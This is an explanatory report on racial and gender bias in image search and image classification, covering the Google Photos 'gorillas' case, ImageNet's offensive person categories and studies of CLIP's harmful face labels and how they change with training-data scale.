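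The 2025 study ran a similar experiment on age with 459 people. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age of people in the occupation to be 1.75 years lower than the control group did, while those who uploaded a picture of a man estimated it to be 0.64 years higher. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so people who already thought of an occupation as young and female may have been more likely to pick a woman.

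Rohrbach and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the pictures at random. They showed 607 people in the United States and Britain an imitation page of Google results for the lower house of their national legislature, with either equal numbers of men and women or nine men for each woman. After seeing the male-dominated page, participants underestimated women's actual share of seats by an average of 10.9 percentage points. After the balanced page, the average error was close to zero, which weakens the objection that an equal split would mislead people. But in another experiment, with 781 Americans, balanced pages led to slight overestimates.

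Participants who thought there were fewer women in parliament also tended to rate female candidates' chances lower, but this indirect effect was only 0.17 points on a scale from −5 to 5. The male-dominated page was also much more extreme than typical results for parliaments, so the smaller distortions that audits usually find would probably have smaller effects.

In the experiment Leidinger mentioned, stereotypical autocomplete suggestions changed how people rated job applicants, which is some evidence that autocomplete has a similar effect. Most image search studies measured beliefs within minutes of a single session. People may see similar pictures for years, and the effects could build up, but these experiments did not test that.

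### Noble's argument about commercial ranking

Safiya Noble, a scholar of information and race, disputes the view that degrading search results merely reflect public prejudice. Her 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression* describes how a Google search for "black girls" in 2011 led mainly to pornography. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (Makhortykh et al., 2021) notes that Noble closely examined a selection of such searches and found multiple cases of Google promoting racist and misogynistic representations.

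Noble begins her explanation by pointing out that Google is an advertising business, not a public library. Its ranking favours sites that attract links and visitors, and companies with money can hire specialists to improve their position. The pornography industry had strong reasons to compete for a phrase like "black girls", and Black girls had neither the numbers nor the money to outrank it. The results could therefore degrade them even if most people who typed the phrase wanted something else.

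The strongest evidence against commerce as the main cause comes from Wikipedia, which carries no advertising. Guilbeault and colleagues found the same kind of gender bias in its images as in Google's. They also found that the Google images came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock photo websites. If the pictures that volunteers and bloggers chose are already biased, commercial ranking is not necessary to produce the bias.

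This reply is more convincing for ordinary stereotypes than for Noble's own examples. The Wikipedia comparison measured how often men and women appeared, not whether the pictures sexualised Black women. Pornography is also a commercial product, and its prominence in the 2016 video search for Asian teenagers is closer to the pattern Noble described than to anything a volunteer encyclopedia would produce.

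Kay and colleagues found that participants gave higher ratings to whole pages of image results when the pages matched the stereotype of the occupation. A company that ranks pictures to satisfy its users therefore has a business reason to keep the stereotype, even if no advertiser pays for it. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to notice that results are biased, so complaints may do little to counter this incentive.

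## Image classifiers with fixed labels and the Google Photos case

Unlike an image search engine, which finds pictures that match a typed query, a photo classifier assigns labels to a picture. Photo apps use classifiers so that people can search their photos for a dog or a holiday without writing captions.

### How a photograph gets its label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that record the colour of each dot. A neural network, a program made of many layers of simple calculations, turns this grid into an embedding and then into one raw score for each label in the label set. A common formula called softmax converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

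share for a label = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all labels

Here e is about 2.718. Engineers often treat the largest share as the classifier's confidence in its chosen label. Because the shares add up to 1, the classifier cannot output "none of these" unless its designers add that option.

Suppose a photograph of a zebra gets raw scores of 3 for "horse", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "car". The table shows each label's share in three cases. In the first, the label set has no "zebra". In the second, it includes "zebra", but the network has learned from too few zebras and the label's raw score is 2. In the third, the network has learned from plenty of zebras and the raw score is 5.

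| Label | No "zebra" label | "Zebra" poorly learned | "Zebra" well learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | – | 24% | 86% |
| Horse | 84% | 64% | 12% |
| Dog | 11% | 9% | 2% |
| Car | 4% | 3% | 1% |

Without a "zebra" label, the classifier cannot label a zebra correctly, yet it assigns 84% confidence to "horse". Adding the label does not help if the network was trained on too few images of zebras, because it still gives "horse" the highest score.

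Many photo apps score each label separately, so one picture can be labelled both "beach" and "dog", and a picture with only low scores can stay unlabelled. This avoids forcing every picture into exactly one label, but a wrong label can still score highly if the network never learned to tell two things apart. Newer models can also choose among labels a user writes at the time of use.

Much research on image classifiers uses a set of 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) note that only three of these categories describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Given a photo of a surgeon, a classifier limited to these labels can answer "scuba diver" or name an object in the operating theatre, but it cannot answer "surgeon" or even "person". Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in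 which classifiers trained on this set made mistakes that matched racial stereotypes.

### What happened in 2015

Google released Photos as a separate app in May 2015. On 28 June Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer from Brooklyn, noticed that it had sorted his pictures by content. CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* reports that the app had correctly grouped his pictures of aeroplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and cars, and some of a graduation. But it had put pictures of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, under the heading "Gorillas".

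Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. About two hours later Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, asked for permission to examine Alciné's account data. BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015) quotes Zunger as saying the error was high on his list of bugs "you 'never' want to see happen". If he meant this literally, at least one person at Google had recognised the danger before the app's release.

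Google's first fix did not work, so the company stopped using the "gorilla" tag, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) reports that the solution came 14 hours after the complaint. Google told CBS News that it was "appalled and genuinely sorry".

PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* also quotes Zunger promising two longer-term fixes, one for better recognition of dark-skinned faces and the other concerning "words to be careful about in photos of people". An app could, for example, withhold animal labels whenever it detects a person. Most photographs of gorillas would keep their label, but the rule would fail whenever the app did not detect the person, which is when an insulting label is most likely.

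The fullest explanation of the error came eight years later, in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology said the company had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people and had asked too few employees to test the feature before its release. Their account fits Zunger's promise to improve the recognition of dark-skinned faces. But they are anonymous and gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap in the data was or whether closing it would have been enough to prevent the error.

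Google later had a similar problem with its Nest home-security camera, which mistook some Black people for animals. According to a person familiar with the incident, Google caught the error in internal testing and fixed it before customers could use the product. The case suggests that testing before release can find such mistakes, at least when they are frequent enough for testers to see them.

Other companies made similar errors. WNYC reports complaints that the photo site Flickr had tagged people as "animals" and concentration camps as "jungle gyms". In 2021 Facebook apologised after automatically asking users who had watched a newspaper's video featuring Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about "Primates". Humans are primates, so the word was correct, but here it carried the same insult as "gorillas". Replacing a risky label with a broader one does not always remove the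 offence.

### Why a rare mistake can outweigh a useful label

Standard training gives a mistaken "gorilla" the same weight as a mistaken "dog", although people do not. Suppose a right label is worth 1 unit to users and a wrong one costs C units. If the label is right with probability p, the average gain from showing it is:

gain = p − (1 − p) × C

The gain is positive only if p is greater than C ÷ (C + 1). If confusing a cat with a dog does 1 unit of harm (C = 1), the app should show the label whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If calling a person a gorilla does 10,000 units of harm (C = 10,000), the app should show the label only above 99.99%. The 10,000 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure an insult and a convenient search in the same units, but even 1,000 units of harm would require about 99.9%.

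An app with a very low error rate can still fall short of this standard. Selier (2024), in *Ask Photos*, put uploads to Google Photos at more than six billion a day. If Google Photos wrongly labeled a person as a gorilla in one photograph per million, it would make about 6,000 such errors daily.

Suppose the billion photographs include 100,000 of real gorillas and the app finds 90% of them. Users gain 90,000 units from the right labels and lose 10 million from the wrong ones. To break even, the app could make at most nine errors in the billion photographs. Because gorillas are so rare in people's albums, even the low original error rate would make about 1.1% of the "gorilla" labels wrong, more than 100 times the acceptable share.

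Rare mistakes like these barely affect a classifier's average accuracy. If a classifier labels 99% of a million test photographs correctly, fixing a single "gorilla" error raises its accuracy only to 99.0001%. Average accuracy can also stay high when errors are much more frequent but affect a small group. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 test photographs show people with dark skin, and the classifier mislabels 10% of these but only 1% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 98.8%.

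Errors this rare are also hard to find in advance. At one error per million, employees who tried the app on 100,000 photographs would have about a 10% chance of seeing one. This assumes that errors are spread evenly, and in 2015 they were not. Alciné wrote that the app mislabelled only his pictures with this friend, so the error rate for those pictures was evidently far higher than average. Testing photographs of many different people is therefore more likely to expose such errors than testing more photographs of the same employees.

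Raising the threshold to 99.99% works only if labels with a confidence score of 99.99% are right 9,999 times in 10,000. If they are right only 99% of the time, there are 100 errors per 10,000 labels instead of one, and each label shown loses about 99 units on average. Softmax shares do not guarantee this accuracy, since a classifier can confidently label a zebra "horse".

Checking the scores takes a lot of data. To be 95% sure that a label is wrong no more than once in 10,000 uses, engineers would have to check a random sample of about 30,000 photographs with that label and find no errors. They would also have to check the scores separately for different groups of people, because scores that are reliable on average can be far too high for photographs of dark-skinned people. A company that cannot do this has a good reason to withhold the label entirely.

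### The tests of 2018 and 2023

MIT Technology Review's *Google Photos Still Has a Problem with Gorillas* (2018) reports that Wired tested the app on a collection of animal pictures. Google had still not properly fixed the problem and was suppressing labels for many primates.

In 2023 The New York Times tested Google Photos and three competitors with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects.

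| Service | Search for other animals | Search for gorillas |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Found most of them, including cats and kangaroos | Found nothing |
| Apple Photos | Found them accurately | Found only pictures containing the word, such as one of Gorilla Tape |
| Microsoft OneDrive | Found nothing | Found nothing |
| Amazon Photos | Returned too many animals | Returned many kinds of primate |

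Google Photos also found no baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included all of them. Both Google's and Apple's apps found lemurs, which are primates but look much less like humans.

Forty-four images are far too few to measure a rare error, and the test did not cover whether any of the apps still confused people with apes. But they are enough to show that an app blocks certain words, because an app that can find a kangaroo and a lemur is unlikely to miss every monkey and ape by accident. Google confirmed that it had blocked these labels because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple declined to comment.

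There is also evidence that the blocked systems could recognise the animals. The New York Times tested Google Lens, a tool that searches the web with a photograph, on a picture of a gorilla. Lens did not name the animal but returned pictures of other gorillas. *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), a post on Apple's support forum, describes an iPhone that found nothing for "monkey" but showed the monkeys in a search for "animals". Apparently, both systems had learned to group the pictures correctly, and the companies had suppressed the animals' names.

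The 2023 test is the last known test of how Google Photos handles primates. Google has since added Ask Photos, a search feature based on its Gemini models that it still calls experimental. According to Google's help page, a simple search such as "dog" first brings up a page of results, while Gemini continues working on harder questions.

Reports about Ask Photos, the new search feature, don't establish whether Google's old block on primate labels still applies. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) mentions complaints that Ask Photos often struggles with tasks such as finding a monkey at the zoo. The block could explain this, but so could the generally poor results that the same users complained about.

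Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user who got no results for "cannabis" or "marijuana" in either Ask Photos or the classic search, although "hemp" brought up the user's pictures of cannabis. If the account is accurate, Google Photos still blocked particular words in August 2026, but the article does not show whether "gorilla" was among them.

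### Whether removing the label was right

Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, joined the company after the incident and worked with the Photos team. She told The New York Times that she had supported removing the label "at least for a while", because people seldom need to label a gorilla and a mistake perpetuates a harmful stereotype. She also said that with billions of users, even an error that affects one person in a billion will come to light, and that a single mistake can have "massive social ramifications". She was essentially weighing the harm of a mistake against the usefulness of the label, and this reasoning does not depend on how accurate the classifier is in general.

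Removing the word "gorilla" from a photo app does not make the underlying network any better at recognising people. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, objected that the problem itself needs solving and asked, "How can we trust this software for other scenarios?" According to the same newspaper article, police use image recognition to look for suspects, where a system that handles dark-skinned faces badly could do much more damage than a wrong caption.

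Ordóñez suspected that Google and Apple could by then distinguish people from apes, but that they feared for their reputations if the feature failed again. A Google spokesman said the company had improved its technology by working with experts and retraining on more diverse images. Because the label was blocked, users could not check whether the classifier had improved. Alciné told the newspaper that he would "forever have no faith in this A.I."

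Mitchell's argument justifies withholding the label, but not keeping secret how far the repair had progressed. Google could have withheld the label and still published error rates for photographs of people with different skin tones, or let independent researchers test the classifier. Her phrase "at least for a while" also implies a review, but the block was still in place eight years later. The lack of public evidence that the system recognises Black people reliably is more serious than the missing feature, which is a small loss because people rarely search their albums for apes.

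The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was pessimistic about teaching a classifier to avoid offence. He told WNYC that people would have to explain to the machine why specific mistakes are wrong, using thousands or even millions of examples. He thought it was up to companies to decide whether to use the technology despite such mistakes.

When AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* raised a later case, Google replied that an accurate model may learn or even amplify biases in real-world data. This resembles its defence of autocomplete, but it does not explain the 2015 error, because correctly labelled photographs would not teach an accurate classifier to call a person a gorilla.

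### How slurs became labels in ImageNet

Some label sets contain words that no classifier should apply to anybody, unlike "gorilla," which is a suitable label for the animal. The full ImageNet collection, released in 2011, had more than 14 million images in 21,841 categories, including 2,832 for people. Its creators took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began building in 1985. A dictionary has good reason to record slurs, because people use them, but a classifier trained on images labeled with slurs can apply them to people.

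The ImageNet team had tried to prevent this in 2009 by removing categories whose WordNet definition carried a warning such as "offensive" or "slur". Yang and colleagues, some of whom had helped create ImageNet, acknowledge that the filter missed some offensive categories and others with offensive synonyms.

The team then collected pictures by entering the words into image search engines, whose results were only about 10% accurate, and paid online workers to pick out the pictures that matched. People tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a particular thing, so the workers approved some pictures on weak evidence. This helps explain how ImageNet came to have pictures for words that describe nothing visible. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) mentions two examples, "debtor" and "snob".

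Harmless labels could end up with stereotyped pictures in the same way. The pictures for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines had returned the most distinctive pictures, and workers had agreed most readily on those.

In 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford made these categories visible with ImageNet Roulette, a website that assigned one to any portrait a user uploaded. Johnson (2019), in *Everyday people*, reports being wrongly labelled a "draftsman". Other users received racist slurs, according to The Art Newspaper (2019). Paglen and Crawford called the project "a provocation" and wanted to show that sorting people like this has no scientific basis and can seriously harm them.

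The website was good evidence of what ImageNet contained and what a classifier trained on it could do, but much weaker evidence about commercial products. Princeton University's *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets* notes that researchers had rarely used the person categories.

ImageNet's researchers announced a clean-up on 17 September 2019, five days after Paglen and Crawford opened an exhibition on the same subject. Yang and colleagues say they had started the project a year earlier, and they had disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019. The publicity may have hastened the announcement, but by their account it did not prompt the work.

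They filtered the categories in two steps. First, 12 graduate students from four countries flagged words that were offensive in themselves, such as slurs, or could offend if misapplied, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist". This eliminated 1,593 categories with 600,040 images. Online workers then rated how easily they could picture each of the remaining 1,239 categories on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 158 scored at least 4, among them "skier" and "cashier".

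The ratings did not always match what a photograph can show. "Daughter" received the maximum score, probably because many people can picture a daughter, but nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. Engineers also can't use a classifier's accuracy to decide which labels make sense. In a test with 143 categories, a classifier recognised "ancient", meaning a person from ancient times, 89% of the time, because many of the pictures showed distinctive old objects instead of people. Yang and colleagues also stress that "safe" means only that the word for a category is inoffensive, and that it may still be wrong to infer the category from someone's appearance.

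In March 2021 ImageNet announced that it had removed 2,702 person categories from the full collection. That would leave 130, slightly fewer than the paper had proposed keeping. The 1,000 categories that most researchers use did not change.

Luccioni and Crawford (a co-creator of ImageNet Roulette) found that problematic images and categories remained. They object to any dataset that sorts people's identities into fixed categories by appearance, so a better list of words would not satisfy them. That objection is strongest for labels such as "debtor" and weaker for "skier", which describes a visible activity.

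They also checked which version of ImageNet developers were using. Of 65 models in a popular software library, only one was trained on the cleaned full collection, although 20 had been trained since its release. Another 24 were trained on the 2011 version, which the official website no longer offered. Developers often replace the original label set before using a model, so these 24 would not necessarily label anyone with a slur, but they had been trained on the pictures and categories that ImageNet's creators had decided to remove.

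## Image-text models that choose among labels supplied by the user

The photo apps in the last section used labels their designers had chosen. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that sorts pictures into whatever categories a user types. Google could remove the label "gorilla" from its own app, but that kind of fix does not work when users write the labels.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and took at most 20,000 picture-text pairs for each so that common subjects would not dominate. The captions took the place of hand-made labels, whether or not they were accurate or fair.

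CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns a picture into an embedding, and the other turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pictures with their captions, which allows about 1.07 billion possible pairings, only 32,768 of them right. The training program adjusts both networks so that the right pairs become more similar and the wrong pairs less similar. It measures similarity by the angle between the two embeddings:

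cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the numbers in the picture's embedding, b₁ to bₙ are those in the text's embedding, and the length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Learning any pattern that helps match pictures with captions reduces the model's training loss. If the word "criminal" appears more often with pictures of men than of women, signs that a picture shows a man help the model match it with that word. The training objective does not distinguish this pattern from the tendency of beach pictures to have captions about beaches.

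To classify a picture, a user writes the candidate labels, often in a sentence such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP turns each sentence into an embedding and picks the one most similar to the picture's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training examples for those labels. On the 1,000 ImageNet categories, CLIP matched the accuracy of a well-known older classifier without using any of the 1.28 million labelled pictures that classifier was trained on.

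CLIP then converts the similarities into shares with softmax, the same formula that photo classifiers use. The similarities are usually close together, so CLIP multiplies each one by a number it learned in training, at most 100, to get the label's raw score.

An invented photograph of a boy, scored with a multiplier of 100, shows how much a label's share depends on the other labels.

| Label | Similarity to the photograph | Share without "child" | Share with "child" |
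|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.20 | 27% | 2% |
| Thief | 0.21 | 73% | 5% |
| Child | 0.24 | – | 94% |

When the only labels are "man" and "thief", the model gives "thief" an apparently confident 73%, although it fits the photograph only slightly better than "man" and neither fits well. Adding the label "child" reduces the share for "thief" to 5%, even though the photograph is exactly as similar to "thief" as before.

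Softmax also limits the effect of adding a label. A new label reduces the share of every existing label by the same proportion, so "thief" has 2.7 times the share of "man" in both columns. Adding a label can therefore change a picture's result from "thief" to the new label, but it can't change a result from another label to "thief".

Radford and colleagues found a similar dependence on the labels supplied when they tested CLIP on surveillance camera images. CLIP chose the right description from a list of at least six 91.8% of the time. When they added a description that was nearly right, such as one with the wrong colour of car, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the nearly right description 40.7% of the time.

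### OpenAI's test on faces

OpenAI tested its own model, CLIP, for offensive labels. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) ran it on 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, sex and age. CLIP had 21 labels to choose from. Fourteen combined one of seven races with a sex, and the other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". None of those seven could be correct, since every picture showed a person and a face contains no evidence of a crime.

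CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of the pictures. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of the pictures of males and 9.8% of the pictures of females. The rates differed widely by race. The last column shows the combined rate for both kinds of label.

| FairFace category | Non-human labels | Crime-related labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% | 30.8% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% | 30.4% |
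| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% | 32.0% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% | 21.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Black people received non-human labels, the same insult as in the Google Photos case, about twice as often as any other group. White and Indian people received crime-related labels most often, contrary to the expected stereotype. Reporting only the combined rate of harmful labels would hide the worst result, the non-human labeling of Black people, because the combined rates for Black, white and Indian people are nearly equal. Almost half of the harmful labels given to Black people were non-human, compared with less than a fifth of those given to white people.

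Competition between the labels explains only part of the low rate of crime-related labels for Black people, since a picture labelled "gorilla" cannot also be labelled "thief". Even after excluding pictures that got a non-human label, 19% of pictures of Black people got a crime-related label, compared with 26% of pictures of white people.

The wording of the ordinary labels may be another reason. Each named a race, and caption writers seldom mention that somebody is white. If CLIP's training data included few captions like "a white man", a picture of a white man might match that label only weakly, making CLIP more likely to choose "criminal" instead. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

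CLIP also gave about 14% of people aged 20 or under a non-human label and about 18% a crime-related one. When the researchers added the label "child" and ran the test again, the share of people aged 10 to 19 given any harmful label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. The share among people in their thirties barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

The original label set described people only as men or women of various races. With no good option for a child, the model labeled many pictures of children "animal" or "thief". Adding a label for children could only have lowered the rates of harmful labels, but the size of the drop suggests that about half of the harmful labels for teenagers depended on the lack of that option.

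The model was the same in both runs. Anyone who leaves out "child" will get the old results, and even with that label included, about one teenager in seven received a harmful label. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that people who use CLIP need to learn how to design label sets. This places a lot of responsibility on users. If a shop offered CLIP only the labels "customer" and "shoplifter", it would get an answer for every face, and the output would not indicate that the question made no sense.

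The threshold for accepting a label also matters. The researchers gave CLIP 300 occupations and photographs of members of the US Congress, and accepted every label whose probability passed a threshold. At 4%, the leading labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. An even split among 300 labels would give each 0.33%, so these associations were weak, and a sensible threshold would hide them. But a search tool that ranks a whole photo collection by its similarity to "housekeeper" has no such threshold and could reveal them.

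### Does more training data make the labels worse?

OpenAI did not release the image-text pairs it used to train CLIP, so outside researchers have mostly studied LAION, a family of public collections that link to pictures on the web and include their alt text, the short description that a website attaches to an image. LAION-400M has about 400 million pairs, and LAION-2B, the English part of the later LAION-5B, has about 2.3 billion. The OpenCLIP project trained models of the same design on each collection, so researchers can compare them.

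Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*. They used 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had consented, been paid and stated their own race and sex. Every subject wore the same grey T-shirt and had a neutral expression. The label set contained OpenAI's seven harmful labels and one acceptable one, "human being".

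With the larger collection, the model labelled 41.3% of Black women "criminal", up from 21.2%, and 77.4% of Black men, up from 14.0%. The share of all faces labelled "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4%. Accuracy on ImageNet, the usual test, rose from 73.9% to 75.4%, so an engineer who looked only at that test would have seen a small improvement.

The pattern did not hold for other designs. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues extended the test to 14 models in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024). The table shows the share of Black men labelled "criminal" by three designs. The figures for the largest design come from the 2023 paper. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a common measure of its size.

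| Design | Trained on LAION-400M | Trained on LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (150 million parameters) | 89.0% | 49.5% |
| ViT-B-32 (151 million parameters) | 99.5% | 79.6% |
| ViT-L-14 (428 million parameters) | 14.0% | 77.4% |

Training on more data made the large model much worse on this measure but improved both smaller models. The highest rate, nearly every Black man in the set, came from a small model trained on the smaller collection. These results do not support a general rule that more data produces more racist labels.

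Training the large model on more data mainly changed which hostile label it gave Black men. "Criminal" rose by about 63 percentage points, while "suspicious person" fell by about 65. The model trained on less data had already given most of these men a hostile label. The non-human labels scored close to zero in all the models.

Racial differences persisted at both sizes. In the ViT-B-16 model, the rates for Black and white men both fell steeply, with the rate for white men dropping from 62.6% to 26.9%, but the gap between the two groups narrowed only from 26 to 23 percentage points. Across the models, Black and Latino people received the label "criminal" more often than white and Asian people.

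### Forced choice and small sets of faces

One objection to these tests is that they force the model to choose among bad options. Seven of the eight labels were insulting, and the eighth, "human being", is an odd caption for a portrait, so a model trained on captions may score it as a poor match for any photograph of a person. Birhane and colleagues concede that someone could reverse their results by replacing "human being" with a synonym, or by choosing other labels or models. They reply that they used the standard wording and the example code supplied with the models, and still could not avoid the harmful labels.

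Both research groups tested the same large version of OpenAI's own CLIP, so their results give an idea of how much the set-up matters. The model gave a harmful label to between about 15% and 21% of the FairFace pictures when it also had 14 ordinary labels to choose from. It gave one to nearly 87% of the Chicago faces, where the only alternative was "human being". The labels may not account for the whole difference, because the photographs differ too. The Chicago pictures look rather like police mugshots, showing people with blank expressions against a plain white background.

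Forced choice is a good reason not to quote any of these percentages as the rate at which CLIP assigns insulting labels in ordinary use. It is a weaker objection to the comparisons between groups, because everyone in the Chicago set wore the same clothes and was classified using the same eight labels. The awkwardness of "human being" as a label does not explain why CLIP labeled Black men "criminal" more often than white men.

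The face database includes 197 Black people, roughly 100 of each sex. With 100 faces, a rate of 41% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a rise from 14% to 77% is too large to be an accident of who was photographed. But the set is too small and uniform to represent real pictures, in which people smile, turn away or stand in a kitchen.

The small number of models is a more serious problem. For the large design, the comparison rests on a single collection of each size, and the two collections also differed in their filtering. LAION's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to drop pairs whose picture and text had a low cosine similarity, as *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) describes. The minimum was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the larger collection, which let in looser matches. A change in the labels could come from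 the extra data, the weaker filter or chance differences between training runs.

In a companion paper, *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) looked for a cause in the captions. They ran a hate-speech detector over 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B, and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection. That figure is cautious because it compares the top of the margin of error for LAION-400M with the bottom of the margin for LAION-2B. The estimated rates were 0.298% and 0.344%, a difference of about 15%.

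The rate rose from about 30 to 34 captions per 10,000. Some of these may be false positives, since hate-speech detectors often misjudge text that mentions minorities. Such a small increase is unlikely to explain by itself why "criminal" became five times as common for Black men, but it contradicts the hope that a bigger collection will dilute the bad captions. At these rates, the full LAION-400M collection would contain about 1.2 million flagged captions and the full LAION-2B collection about 8 million.

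Filtering with CLIP could also feed a model's associations back into later data, as autocomplete does, but through the model's similarity scores rather than users' clicks. Birhane and colleagues show four photographs of Black people whose similarity to "a photo of a criminal" rose above 0.28 in the model trained on LAION-2B. If a website had published those photographs with that caption, a filter based on this model would have kept them, while one based on the LAION-400M model would have rejected them, though four examples are too few to show how often this happens.

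*DataComp* (2023), a project to find better ways of choosing image-text data, also repeated OpenAI's face test. Its models rarely gave people non-human labels but labelled a significant proportion of them as criminals. A developer who checked only for the Google Photos error would have missed the criminal labels.

*DataComp* also showed that the selection of training data can matter more for accuracy than its quantity. A model trained on all 12.8 billion of its pairs scored 72.3% on ImageNet, while one trained on a carefully chosen 1.4 billion scored 79.2%. According to later work on LAION, a 2025 study by Al Sahili and colleagues found stronger gender and racial skew in OpenCLIP's models and suggested that the composition of the data also matters more than its size for social bias.

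Training on more data may still make a model's prejudices more like those of humans. People readily judge a stranger's character from the face alone. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that the size of a CLIP model's training dataset predicts how closely the structure of these biases in the model resembles that in humans. This resemblance is separate from the number of offensive labels, so it can increase even when the model applies the label "criminal" less often.

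### Tracing associations from captions to models

Most of the studies above infer what a model learned from the labels it produces. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) instead described the people in the training data. They downloaded the roughly 376 million image-text pairs still available and used software to draw a box around every person it detected. After they discarded boxes too small to judge, about 200 million remained, in 108 million pictures. They gave each of these boxes labels for perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity, along with a written description.

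The researchers had three models label a sample of boxes, then trained their own classifiers on the labels where the models agreed, with a few exceptions. To check the automatic labels, two people labelled 648 of the pictures by hand. On race and ethnicity, they agreed with the classifier about as well as they agreed with each other (0.64 and 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The classifier's labels for race are therefore only moderately reliable, about as reliable as a human's guess. The classifier marked race as unclear for more than half of the boxes.

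About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% women. White people made up about 28%, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. To look for associations with crime, Girrbach and colleagues took the pictures whose alt text contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of them with its share of the whole collection.

| Group | Difference from the group's usual share |
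|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people appeared beside crime words about three times as often as their numbers would predict. The text around them was also the most negative. Among non-neutral captions, 40% of those for Middle Eastern people were negative, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women. The themes most typical of Middle Eastern men included weapons and the military, while those for white women included pregnancy, flowers and surfing.

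When a caption contains a crime word, the person in the picture may be a victim, a lawyer or a police officer rather than the accused. Many pictures of the Middle East on English-language websites probably come from war reporting. CLIP's training pulls the embedding of a picture towards the embedding of its whole caption, whatever the person's role, so a photograph of a bombing victim can strengthen the same association as a mugshot.

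These figures match OpenAI's earlier findings for men but match poorly for race, although Girrbach and colleagues say that they confirm those findings. In OpenAI's FairFace test, men received more crime labels than women, and white people had the highest rate of crime labels of any racial group. In LAION-400M, however, white people appear beside crime words less often than expected. OpenAI trained CLIP on a different dataset, so the two results need not agree.

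The researchers then measured how well the data predicts a model's gender bias. They used thousands of words for kinds of people, many of them from the 2024 study of Google images by Guilbeault and colleagues. For each word, they found the captions that contained it and calculated what share of the accompanying pictures showed only women, leaving out pictures with both sexes. If 800 such pictures for "nurse" showed women and 200 showed men, the share would be 80%. They measured the model's bias for the same word as follows:

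model bias = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation of all the similarities

A positive result means the model places the word closer to pictures of women. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the similarities vary, puts all the words on a common scale.

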